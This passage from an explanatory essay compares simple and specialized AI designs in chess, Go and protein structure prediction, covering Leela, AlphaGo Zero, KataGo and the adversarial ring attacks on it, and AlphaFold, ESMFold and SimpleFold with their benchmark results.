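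They also measured how much the chess-specific design mattered. In a small network, a more flexible way of representing the relations between squares raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 57.4 to 59.3 percent, more than the roughly 1.5 percentage points that doubling the network's size would have added. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea with a component that recomputes the relations between squares for each position.

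Of these networks, DeepMind's has the fewest parts designed for chess. It receives the board as a line of text and learns the geometry during training. It is also weaker than Leela's networks and takes much more computation to run. A much larger network might eventually not need the chess-specific parts, but at the sizes people have tested, those parts add strength for little extra computation.

### Where the search went

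DeepMind's run-time program is simpler than a search program because it has no tree and no rules for deciding which lines to extend or abandon. Stockfish did the search earlier, when it labeled 15.3 billion moves. At 50 milliseconds per move, the labeling took the equivalent of 8,864 days, or 24 years, of running without a break on one machine. Ruoss and colleagues note that their method needs a strong player to supply the labels and is unlikely to produce a much better one.

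Leela's networks also depend on search, but on Leela's own rather than Stockfish's. They learn from self-play games in which Leela searches before each move. The search visits promising moves more often, and the network learns to predict each move's share of the visits. If 420 of 600 visits go to one move, the network is trained to give that move a probability of 70 percent.

Monroe and Chalmers trained their largest network on 500 million such games, each with roughly 200 positions. The program that played these games searched 600 positions per move, or around 60 trillion in total. The trained network can choose a move by evaluating one position.

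Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve Leela's network by training it on games played without search. The network chose moves according to its own preferences and was trained to favor those that raised its estimated chances. With no other constraint, it collapsed onto a single line of play. The researchers prevented this by penalizing the network when it dropped moves that the original version had rated highly. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 94.9 percent of a set of puzzles, up from 93.9 percent, and played as well as before or slightly better. This stage used no search, but the original preferences that kept the network stable had come from search.

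A version trained only on puzzles made the largest tactical gains in the study but lost roughly 260 Elo points in games. The puzzle scores that people often quote can therefore be a poor guide to playing strength. Leela's reply to DeepMind relied on puzzles, so the tournament results are better evidence for its claim.

### Unusual positions

DeepMind's network solved over 95 percent of the puzzles, though only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, so it wasn't just memorizing positions. Both the puzzles and the training positions came from ordinary games, however. Chess960 is a harder test because it shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, so familiar openings no longer help. DeepMind's smallest network was rated 2054 against opponents on Lichess in ordinary chess but only 1539 against bots in Chess960. The team didn't report a Chess960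 rating for the largest network.

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested knowledge of the rules separately from skill. They trained a 270-million-parameter network on ChessBench to copy the move Stockfish rated best, after removing about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens. DeepMind's program considers only legal moves, but this network could also choose illegal ones, so its choices showed whether it had learned the rules.

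The network made a legal move in every ordinary test position, in 97 percent of those with extra pieces, and in 90 percent of artificial positions with as many as 15 white knights. The quality of its moves fell much faster as the positions became more unusual. It picked Stockfish's first choice in 56 percent of ordinary positions, 30 percent of those with extra pieces, and 2 percent of the artificial ones. Agreement with Stockfish is a rough measure of quality, since a position can have several good moves.

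Full games against deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish gave a similar result. In ordinary chess, the network finished 214 points above one of these versions, but in Chess960 it finished 24 points below the same version. Stockfish can search from any starting position, so shuffling the pieces hardly weakens it. On Lichess, the network's ratings for the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest this is because its human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and openings. Their network was much weaker than DeepMind's best, so the drop may be a different size for DeepMind's.

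### Looking ahead inside the network

A network could do something like a search in its own layers, without a separate search program. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in a Leela network, using puzzles that are hard to solve without thinking ahead. They found that the network's internal values for the square where the best move two turns later would land had an unusually strong effect on its choice. A simple probe, a small model trained to read information from those values, predicted the later move with 92 percent accuracy.

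*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that Leela's network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. This depth varies greatly with the position.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles that a Leela network solved partway through its layers but answered incorrectly in its final output. It attributes these failures to learned preferences that overrode the network's look-ahead. Consistent with this, Miłosz and colleagues found that in 71 percent of the puzzles a newer network failed, the correct move was its second choice.

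*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which BT4 would have missed a mate in one without search. White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8 percent and gave 35.8 percent to a pawn capture. Removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7 percent. A program that tried every legal move and checked for replies would find the mate at once.

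Lin and colleagues also traced which internal features most affected BT4's top two moves in a range of positions. The features for the two moves overlapped by only 7 percent on average. BT4 therefore seems to work on different moves largely separately and in parallel, whereas alpha-beta search uses the result for one move to decide how much of the next to examine.

The fixed number of layers probably limits this kind of look-ahead. Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of a small network while keeping its number of parameters the same. It solved 81.3 percent of the puzzles with 16 layers and 79.5 percent with 32, so extra layers eventually stopped helping. Unlike a search program, these networks can't use extra time to look further ahead in a difficult position.

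### Programs with search still lead

Without search, Leela's value network came within 52 rating points of AlphaZero running 400 simulations per move. That is close to a capability match, but only with a version of AlphaZero that spent about 0.3 seconds on each move. None of these networks is near a frontier match. Even with a search of only 400 simulations, Leela rated 440 points higher than its value network alone.

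The leading programs search far more than that. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) reports CCRL ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search, as of April 19, 2026. These ratings aren't on the same scale as the Lichess ratings or those from DeepMind's tournament.

Better networks have also made programs that search stronger. Monroe and colleagues report that the Chessformer design added over 100 Elo points to Leela, and that versions of Leela combining it with search beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments.

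## Go: from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero and KataGo

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which used human games and handcrafted features, beat a professional player in October 2015. Two years later, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a simpler program that used neither and was far stronger.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Alpha-beta search never worked well in Go, largely because nobody could write a good evaluation function.

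### The parts of AlphaGo

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe a program with six main parts:

- A policy network that learned from 160,000 games between strong amateurs on a Go server. The best version predicted the human move 57 percent of the time.
- A second policy network, which started as a copy of the first and improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. It beat the first in more than 80 percent of games.
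- A value network, which learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each taken from a different game that the second policy network played against itself.
- A rollout policy, a crude but fast move chooser that played a position out to the end of the game. It predicted only 24 percent of human moves, but it took 2 microseconds per move instead of the policy network's 3 milliseconds.
- Handmade input features, in 48 grids the size of the board. They marked facts such as how many stones a move would capture and whether a ladder would work. (A ladder is a chase across the board in which every move threatens a capture.)
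- Monte Carlo tree search, which combined the other parts.

This kind of search runs thousands of simulations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is the position, Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the move, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum runs over all legal moves b, and the constant c controls how much the search explores.

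Suppose c is 1 and there are two moves, A and B. The search has tried A 80 times, with an average result of 0.55, and B 20 times, with an average of 0.50. If the policy network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, A gets 0.55 + 0.7 × 10/81 = 0.636 and B gets 0.50 + 0.3 × 10/21 = 0.643. The next simulation tries B, although A has the higher average result.

When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout and used the score to update every move leading to that position. After the last simulation, it played the move it had tried most often. The search used the policy network trained on human games. The self-play version was a stronger player but worked less well in the search, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. It therefore served only to produce games for training the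 value network.

They also measured the program's strength with parts missing:

| Version of AlphaGo, on one machine | Elo |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without rollouts | 2177 |
| With a simple pattern-based policy instead of the policy network | 2077 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1517 |

Removing the rollouts cost 713 points, so in early 2016 they looked essential. AlphaGo Zero had no rollouts at all.

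### What AlphaGo Zero removed and kept

According to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the rollouts, the pattern-based policies and the handmade features. It also dropped a rule, standard in earlier programs, against filling safe empty points inside one's own groups. A single network with two outputs replaced the separate policy and value networks. Its input was 17 grids showing each player's stones on the current turn and the previous seven, and whose turn it was.

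AlphaGo Zero kept the rules of Go and a simpler form of the tree search, which needs the rules to work out what each move leads to. The network's design still matched the grid of the board, and training used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. DeepMind also borrowed the residual network from image recognition. Its layers add their results to their input instead of replacing it, which makes very deep networks easier to train.

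Silver and Hassabis (2017), announcing AlphaGo Zero, wrote that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. They wanted a method that could work on problems that lack millions of expert examples, so they had a reason to remove human knowledge even if it did no harm in Go.

### How search teaches the network

Training repeats the same cycle:

1. The network starts with random weights, so it has no idea which moves are good.
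2. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself and runs 1,600 simulations before each move.
3. For each position, the program stores the search's move probabilities, π, which depend on how often the search tried each move. It also stores the result, z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
4. The training program draws batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network to fit them better.
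5. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new network plays 400 games against the best one. If it wins more than 55 percent, it takes over the self-play.

The adjustments in step 4 reduce this quantity, called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's predicted result, p is its list of move probabilities, and θ is its weights. The last term is a small penalty on large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorize its examples.

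Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, but the search gives them 25, 70 and 5 percent. The network predicts a result of 0.2, and the player wins. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is −(0.25 log 0.5 + 0.70 log 0.3 + 0.05 log 0.2), or about 1.10. If the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly, the second term would fall to 0.75, its minimum. Training therefore raises the network's probability for the second move from 30 percent toward 70.

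The network can learn from the search because the search usually picks better moves than the network does alone. The search evaluates the positions that the network's suggested moves lead to and averages many estimates. Once the network has learned to pick the same moves without searching, the next search starts from better suggestions and finds still better moves. DeepMind's searchless chess network learned from fixed Stockfish scores, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search improved along with the network it trained. The result z also grounds training in actual game outcomes, because it is determined by the rules rather than by the network's estimates.

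### Results against earlier versions

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match. DeepMind then trained a network twice as deep for 40 days and put it in a tournament with 5 seconds per move:

| Program | Human games, handmade features and rollouts | Hardware during play | Elo |
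|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | No | – | 3,055 |

GPUs are graphics processors that also run neural networks well, and TPUs are chips Google designed to run neural networks. AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier program, by 89 games to 11, so the simpler program surpassed the state of the art and became the best in the world.

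AlphaGo Zero still relied heavily on search. Without it, the network rated 2,130 points lower, slightly below AlphaGo Fan. Later networks play well without search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that, without search, a network from KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time, played at about the level of a top-100 European player.

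### How much the human material mattered

Most of AlphaGo Zero's improvement over AlphaGo Lee came from changes that didn't require removing human knowledge, so its win doesn't show that this knowledge had been holding AlphaGo back. AlphaGo Master used the same type of network, the same search and the same kind of self-play training as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the handmade features and rollouts. It was 1,119 Elo points stronger than AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero was only another 327 points ahead, and differences in network size or training time could explain part of that.

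An experiment on network design supports the same conclusion. DeepMind trained four networks on the same collection of self-play games, using either the old or the residual design, with policy and value either separate or combined. The residual design added over 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks added about 600 more. Combining them simplified the program, but the residual design added to it, increasing the number of layers in the network's main part from 12 to 39.

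DeepMind also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design only to imitate human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. This shows the limits of imitation, but AlphaGo Master is the fairer test of whether human games are a useful starting point, because it then improved through self-play. Human games and features weren't necessary, and giving them up didn't measurably reduce final strength.

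Removing AlphaGo's handcrafted features made some things slower to learn. Those features had included ladders, which are among the first things human beginners learn. AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

### Which costs fell

The hardware needed during play fell from 176 GPUs to 4 TPUs in two years. Training time fell from several months for AlphaGo Lee to three days for the first AlphaGo Zero, but shorter training does not necessarily mean less computation. The three main networks of the 2015 AlphaGo trained on 50 GPUs for three weeks, one day and one week, or about four GPU-years in total, excluding the computation used to generate games for the value network's training data.

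AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, at about 0.4 seconds per move. At 150 moves per game, that is more than nine years of play on one machine, so DeepMind would have needed over a thousand machines playing at once. The 29 million games of the 40-day run come to about 55 years. These are rough estimates, and the chips differ, but replacing human games with self-play clearly took a lot of computation.

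### AlphaZero and MuZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind then generalized the method into a single algorithm, AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) separately, given only the rules of each. AlphaZero dropped the use of rotations and reflections of the board, which don't work in chess because pawns move in only one direction.

MuZero, DeepMind's 2020 successor to AlphaZero, did not need the rules of the game to look ahead. It learned a model that predicted what would follow from each move, and used that model to search. MuZero is simpler than AlphaZero in that people had to supply less knowledge of the task, but its network design is arguably more complicated, because the program also had to learn and run the model.

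### KataGo's return to Go knowledge

AlphaZero's main training run for Go used 5,000 TPUs for several days, or about 41 TPU-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of the method, took about 74 GPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo when both used equal numbers of simulations. KataGo's added complexity let it match the simpler program with about a fiftieth of the training compute.

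KataGo still started from random play and used no human games, but Wu put back some input features from older Go programs, including ladders and the number of empty points next to a group. He also had the network predict the final score and which player would own each point at the end. These predictions aren't used to choose moves, but they make training faster. If a player loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership prediction shows which corner, while the result alone shows only that there was a mistake somewhere.

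Other changes were not specific to Go. One was to vary the length of searches during self-play. The value output benefits from many quick games because each game provides only one result to train on, but the policy output learns better from long searches. KataGo therefore ran a full search on a random quarter of its turns and a much shorter one on the rest, and trained only on the positions with a full search.

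Wu removed the techniques one at a time in shorter training runs and estimated how much longer KataGo would then need to reach the same strength:

| Technique removed | Specific to Go | Training time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score predictions | Yes | 1.65 times |
| Go features and small rules about passing | Yes | 1.55 times |
| Network layers that summarize the whole board | No | 1.60 times |
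| Mix of full and short searches | No | 1.37 times |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 times |
| Forced exploration, with the extra tries removed from the training targets | No | 1.25 times |

These factors multiply to about 9.1, with the Go-specific techniques contributing a factor of 2.6 and the general ones a factor of 3.6. That leaves a large part of the fiftyfold saving unexplained. Wu suspects that several techniques would have helped more in longer runs, and that engineering differences account for some of the rest.

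The techniques may not carry over fully to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that the best way to divide computation between finishing more games and searching more positions can be different for chess than for Go.

KataGo's developers later used its more efficient design to build a much stronger program, which took far more compute to train. Wang and colleagues put the training compute for its strongest 2022 network at over 15,000 GPU-days, roughly 30 times that of the original run.

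### How weak players beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much compute as KataGo's. The researchers stopped this attack by adding a handwritten rule about when KataGo could pass, which barely changed KataGo's strength in normal play.

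They then trained a second adversary against the repaired program. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. The attack won 95.7 percent of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best humans, and 72 percent against the ordinary version at 10 million simulations. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. Human experts have also learned the attack and can beat several of the top programs with it, without a computer's help.

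KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in late 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the result, along with a version of their own that had gone through nine rounds of attack and defense. Each defense worked well against the attacks it had trained on, so they trained new ones:

| Program under attack | New attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
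|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Unnecessary gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Version with nine rounds of defense | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Version with nine rounds of defense | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |

The defenses partly protected the program, especially when it searched deeply, but new attacks still took little compute to train. The separately trained attack used less than 5 percent of the compute that had gone into the defended program. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, and ring attacks beat that version too. They suspect that self-play training causes the weakness, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn how to judge a ring.

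These attacks show the limits of comparing programs by Elo. Elo places all players on one scale, but the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. A simple program could match an elaborate one against ordinary opponents and still have weaknesses the elaborate one lacks. Nobody outside DeepMind can test the original AlphaGo for such weaknesses because DeepMind never released it.

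Evidence from other programs doesn't suggest that simplicity causes this vulnerability. Wang and colleagues cite another team's attack that won 65 percent of its games against a copy of AlphaZero running 800 simulations per move. KataGo, which had many more parts designed for Go, was also vulnerable. The gift attack relies on a rule against repeating positions, even though one of KataGo's handmade inputs marks the moves that this rule forbids.

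## Protein structure: from AlphaFold 2 to plainer networks

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because it could play as many games as it needed, and the rules of Go determined who won. Researchers who predict protein structures can't generate correct answers this way, because each one comes from laboratory work that can take months or years. By 2021, experiments had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, while biologists knew billions of protein sequences. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's breakthrough program from 2020, had many parts designed for proteins. Later programs have removed some of these parts, with mixed results.

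### The task and the scores

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. A prediction program receives the amino acid sequence and must predict the positions of the protein's atoms. The main test is CASP, a contest held every two years with proteins whose structures laboratories have recently solved but not yet made public. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, report that AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone in the 2020 contest, CASP14, was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

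Later comparisons mostly use two scores that run from 0 to 1. TM-score measures how well the overall shapes of the predicted and real structures agree when one is laid over the other. LDDT compares only the distances between atoms that are close together in the real structure, usually within 15 ångströms. Each predicted distance gets a quarter of a point for being within 0.5 ångströms of the true one, and another quarter each for being within 1, 2 and 4. If two atoms are 10 ångströms apart and the program predicts 11.5, the pair gets half a point. A program that folds both halves of a protein correctly but joins them at the wrong angle can therefore get a good LDDT and a poor TM-score.

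### The parts of AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lining up their sequences in a multiple sequence alignment. The largest database held 2.2 billion sequences. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so residues that change together are probably close together. AlphaFold 2 also uses the known structures of a few related proteins, if there are any.

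AlphaFold 2 keeps two tables. One holds the alignment, and the other, called the pair representation, has a cell for every pair of residues. The review *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* points out that earlier programs discarded the alignment after extracting a map of likely contacts from it. AlphaFold 2 instead passes information back and forth between the tables through 48 blocks of layers, which DeepMind named the Evoformer.

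The pair table has to describe a structure that can exist in space. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart. AlphaFold 2 doesn't enforce this rule, but its triangle updates let the cells for A–B and B–C influence the cell for A–C. The two kinds of update are triangle attention and triangle multiplication. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) explains that attention works through each row of the table separately, while multiplication combines different rows. Both take a lot of computation. A protein of 256 residues has 65,536 cells, and with 256 choices for the third residue, there are about 17 million triangles to process in every block.

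The structure module then turns the tables into a 3D shape. It treats the backbone of each residue as a small rigid body with its own position and rotation. All of these bodies start at the same point, and the module moves them step by step. It ignores the links of the chain as it does so, which lets it correct any part without moving the rest. A component called invariant point attention passes information between residues about where they are in space, and its output is the same however the whole protein is rotated.

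Finally, AlphaFold 2 feeds its output back into the network and runs everything three more times, which DeepMind calls recycling. In a 2021 blog post, *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, one of the AlphaFold 2 paper's reviewers joked that DeepMind had answered "yes" to every question about what to include.

### What each part was worth

Jumper and colleagues removed or varied many of these parts. The invariant point attention result below is the reviewer's reading of their data:

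| Part removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| One of two large sequence databases | 0.4 or 0.7 points lower on GDT, a 100-point scale for overall shape |
| Both databases | 6.1 points lower |
| One of the two kinds of triangle update | Lower, but still high |
| Invariant point attention, with recycling kept | Almost unchanged |
| Recycling | Markedly lower |
| Training on the program's own predictions | Considerably lower |
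| Averaging over several runs of the network | Equal or nearly equal, and 8 times faster |
| Final adjustment using a physical model of forces | Unchanged |

Adding up the results of single ablations is risky, as the databases show. Removing each database on its own lowers accuracy by a combined 1.1 points, but removing both together lowers it by 6.1, because each can largely substitute for the other. Accuracy barely changed for most proteins but fell by more than 20 points for a few. It falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 related sequences, while adding sequences beyond about 100 helps little.

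The reviewer was most surprised by the result for invariant point attention, the component that explicitly handles 3D space. With recycling on, AlphaFold 2 predicted structures almost as well without it, apparently because the network had already worked out most of the geometry in the pair table.

### ESMFold: a language model instead of an alignment

ESMFold, which Meta released in 2022, replaced the database search with a protein language model, a transformer trained to fill in hidden amino acids in a very large number of sequences. To do this well, the model has to learn which residues tend to change together, which is some of the information AlphaFold 2 gets from an alignment. ESMFold kept the pair table and the triangle updates.

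In *SimpleFold*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) timed ESMFold and AlphaFold 2 on the same type of chip. For a protein of 512 residues, ESMFold took 7.4 seconds and AlphaFold 2 took 25.5. AlphaFold 2 took only 3 seconds for a short protein in the same test, so its times evidently leave out the database search. The difference in practice is therefore larger.

The loss in accuracy depended on the proteins. On CAMEO22, a set of 183 proteins, ESMFold's average TM-score was 0.853 and AlphaFold 2's was 0.863. On 70 harder proteins from CASP14, the averages were 0.701 and 0.845. ESMFold's developers found that it did about as well as AlphaFold 2 on sequences that the language model could predict well. For less familiar sequences, looking up related sequences still helped a lot.

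### AlphaFold 3: fewer parts around the same core

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It processes the alignment in only 4 blocks and then drops it, so everything learned from the related sequences has to pass through the pair table. The 48 main blocks, now called the pairformer, work on the pair table largely as before.

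AlphaFold 3 replaces AlphaFold 2's structure module with a diffusion model, the kind of network many image generators use. In training, the program adds random noise to the atoms' true positions, and the network learns to recover them. It learns how neighboring atoms fit together when there is little noise, and the overall shape when there is a lot. To make a prediction, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps. This let DeepMind discard the rigid bodies and their rotations, the penalties for chemically impossible bonds, and the layers that guaranteed the same answer regardless of the protein's orientation.

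DeepMind had two reasons for the change, which made the program both more general and simpler. Extending rules written for amino acids to every other kind of molecule would have made them very complicated, and earlier tests on AlphaFold 2 had shown that removing most of the structure module's complexity made only a modest difference.

The new design brought new problems. Some stretches of a protein have no fixed shape, but the diffusion model tended to give them one. DeepMind reduced this by adding predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for groups of proteins, to the training data. Those predictions show these stretches as long loose loops, which AlphaFold 3 learned to copy. AlphaFold 3 also produced the mirror image of part of a molecule in 4.4 percent of cases in one test of proteins with small molecules, and it sometimes placed atoms on top of each other.

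AlphaFold 3 was still more accurate than AlphaFold-Multimer on both single proteins and groups of proteins. The improvement on single proteins is statistically very secure, but not necessarily large. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a 2026 review, also describes the pairformer as a simplification that maintained or improved accuracy. AlphaFold 3 therefore achieved a capability match with AlphaFold 2. It was probably also a frontier match in 2024, since it beat strong specialized tools in all but one of the categories DeepMind tested, but those results don't show how its design compares with the best systems of 2026.

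The most computationally demanding part of the network may be larger than necessary. *Protenix-Mini+* (2025) describes a smaller AlphaFold 3-style model with 16 pairformer blocks instead of 48 and a single block for the alignment. Its developers found this to be a good compromise between accuracy and speed. They kept the triangle updates but looked for ways to do them with less computation.

### SimpleFold: no triangles and no pair table

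Apple's SimpleFold, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025, removed the core itself. It has no alignment, pair table or triangle updates. It consists of general transformer blocks like those in image generators, and it learns by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training mixes the true atom positions x with random noise ε:

x_t = t × x + (1 − t) × ε

At t = 0 the result is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the real structure. The network sees the mixture, the sequence s and the value of t, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the structure by reducing

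loss = (1/N) × ‖v(x_t, s, t) − (x − ε)‖²

where v is its prediction and N is the number of atoms. Suppose one coordinate of an atom should be 10 and the noise puts it at −2. Halfway through, at t = 0.5, the atom is at 4. The correct direction is 10 − (−2) = 12, and following it for the remaining half of the time adds 6, which brings the atom to 10. When SimpleFold predicts a new structure, it starts from noise and takes up to 500 small steps of this kind.

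AlphaFold 2 had layers that gave the same output however the protein was rotated. SimpleFold instead trains on randomly rotated copies of each protein and has to learn that rotation doesn't matter.

SimpleFold still has some protein-specific parts. It groups atoms into residues, takes a typical shape for each amino acid from rule-based chemistry software, and relies on ESM2-3B, a protein language model from the same family as ESMFold's. It also has a second training goal based on LDDT, which measures fine detail. When Wang and colleagues left this goal out of the last stage of training for a mid-sized version, the LDDT on CAMEO22 fell from 0.767 to 0.711, but the TM-score, which measures overall shape, stayed at 0.831.

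| Program | Parameters | CAMEO22 TM-score | CAMEO22 LDDT | CASP14 TM-score | CASP14 LDDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 95 million | 0.863 | 0.816 | 0.845 | 0.778 |
| ESMFold | 710 million | 0.853 | 0.792 | 0.701 | 0.637 |
| SimpleFold, smallest | 94 million | 0.803 | 0.721 | 0.611 | 0.537 |
| SimpleFold, mid-sized | 687 million | 0.829 | 0.775 | 0.680 | 0.630 |
| SimpleFold, largest | 2.86 billion | 0.837 | 0.773 | 0.720 | 0.666 |

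The scores are averages, and SimpleFold's parameter counts exclude its 3-billion-parameter language model. Wang and colleagues emphasize that SimpleFold reaches over 95 percent of AlphaFold 2's performance on most CAMEO22 measures, but most good programs score well on CAMEO22, so the differences between them are hard to see there. On the harder CASP14 proteins, the largest SimpleFold scores slightly higher than ESMFold and far lower than AlphaFold 2.

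The comparison may even favor SimpleFold. Wang and colleagues ran AlphaFold 2 without the structures of related proteins that it can normally use, and AlphaFold 2's experimental training data ended two years earlier than SimpleFold's.

Making SimpleFold bigger helped, as Sutton would predict. Going from the smallest version to the largest, with 30 times the parameters and about four times the data, closed roughly half the gap to AlphaFold 2 on CASP14. On CAMEO22, though, the largest version barely improved on the one with 1.1 billion parameters. The TM-score rose only from 0.833 to 0.837, and the LDDT fell slightly.

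### Run-time compute

Wang and colleagues present SimpleFold as the more efficient design. For a protein of 256 residues, a single pass through its largest network takes about 1.4 trillion operations, compared with 31 trillion for AlphaFold 2. But SimpleFold makes 500 passes at its standard setting, while AlphaFold 2 makes four. SimpleFold therefore uses about 690 trillion operations in total, compared with about 124 trillion for AlphaFold 2 if the 31 trillion figure covers one pass.

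The measured times are consistent with this. At 256 residues, the largest SimpleFold took 37 seconds and AlphaFold 2 took 8. At 1,024 residues, both took about 111 seconds, because the number of triangles grows so quickly with length. SimpleFold can also run with fewer steps. In tests of the mid-sized version, 200 steps gave almost the same accuracy as 500, but with 50 steps the TM-score on CAMEO22 fell from 0.829 to 0.654. At 200 steps, the largest version takes 45 seconds on the longest proteins but is still slower than AlphaFold 2 on short ones. These times exclude AlphaFold 2's database search, which SimpleFold does not need.

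### Learning from AlphaFold's predictions

The largest SimpleFold model trained on about 9 million structures, of which only 160,000 came from experiments. Another 270,000 were AlphaFold 2 predictions, and 8.6 million came from a collection of predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. Earlier systems therefore supplied about 98 percent of the structures, which makes SimpleFold mostly a case of distillation.

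Wang and colleagues tested whether SimpleFold could manage without them. They trained the mid-sized version on experimental structures alone, used it to predict structures for the same sequences, trained a new copy on the confident predictions, and then did this once more:

| Training data for the mid-sized SimpleFold | CAMEO22 TM-score | CASP14 TM-score |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments only | 0.785 | 0.606 |
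| Experiments and its own predictions, first round | 0.798 | 0.644 |
| Experiments and its own predictions, second round | 0.805 | 0.649 |
| Experiments and other systems' predictions | 0.829 | 0.680 |

Training SimpleFold on its own predictions helped about half as much as training it on other systems' predictions. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that SimpleFold doesn't strictly need a more specialized teacher. But AlphaFold 2 also had no such teacher, learning from experimental structures and about 356,000 of its own predictions. It scored 0.845 on the same CASP14 proteins with about a seventh of the parameters, while SimpleFold scored 0.649 under similar conditions. Some of the difference comes from AlphaFold 2's alignments rather than its network, but it fits Jumper and colleagues' explanation that building geometry into the network let AlphaFold 2 learn far more efficiently from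 limited data.

### Which proteins SimpleFold can match

For natural proteins with known relatives, SimpleFold is close to AlphaFold 2 on ordinary cases and well behind on difficult ones. Four years after AlphaFold 2's publication, SimpleFold hasn't fully matched its capability. It hasn't matched the frontier either, since AlphaFold 3 had already improved on AlphaFold 2. Wang and colleagues didn't test AlphaFold 3.

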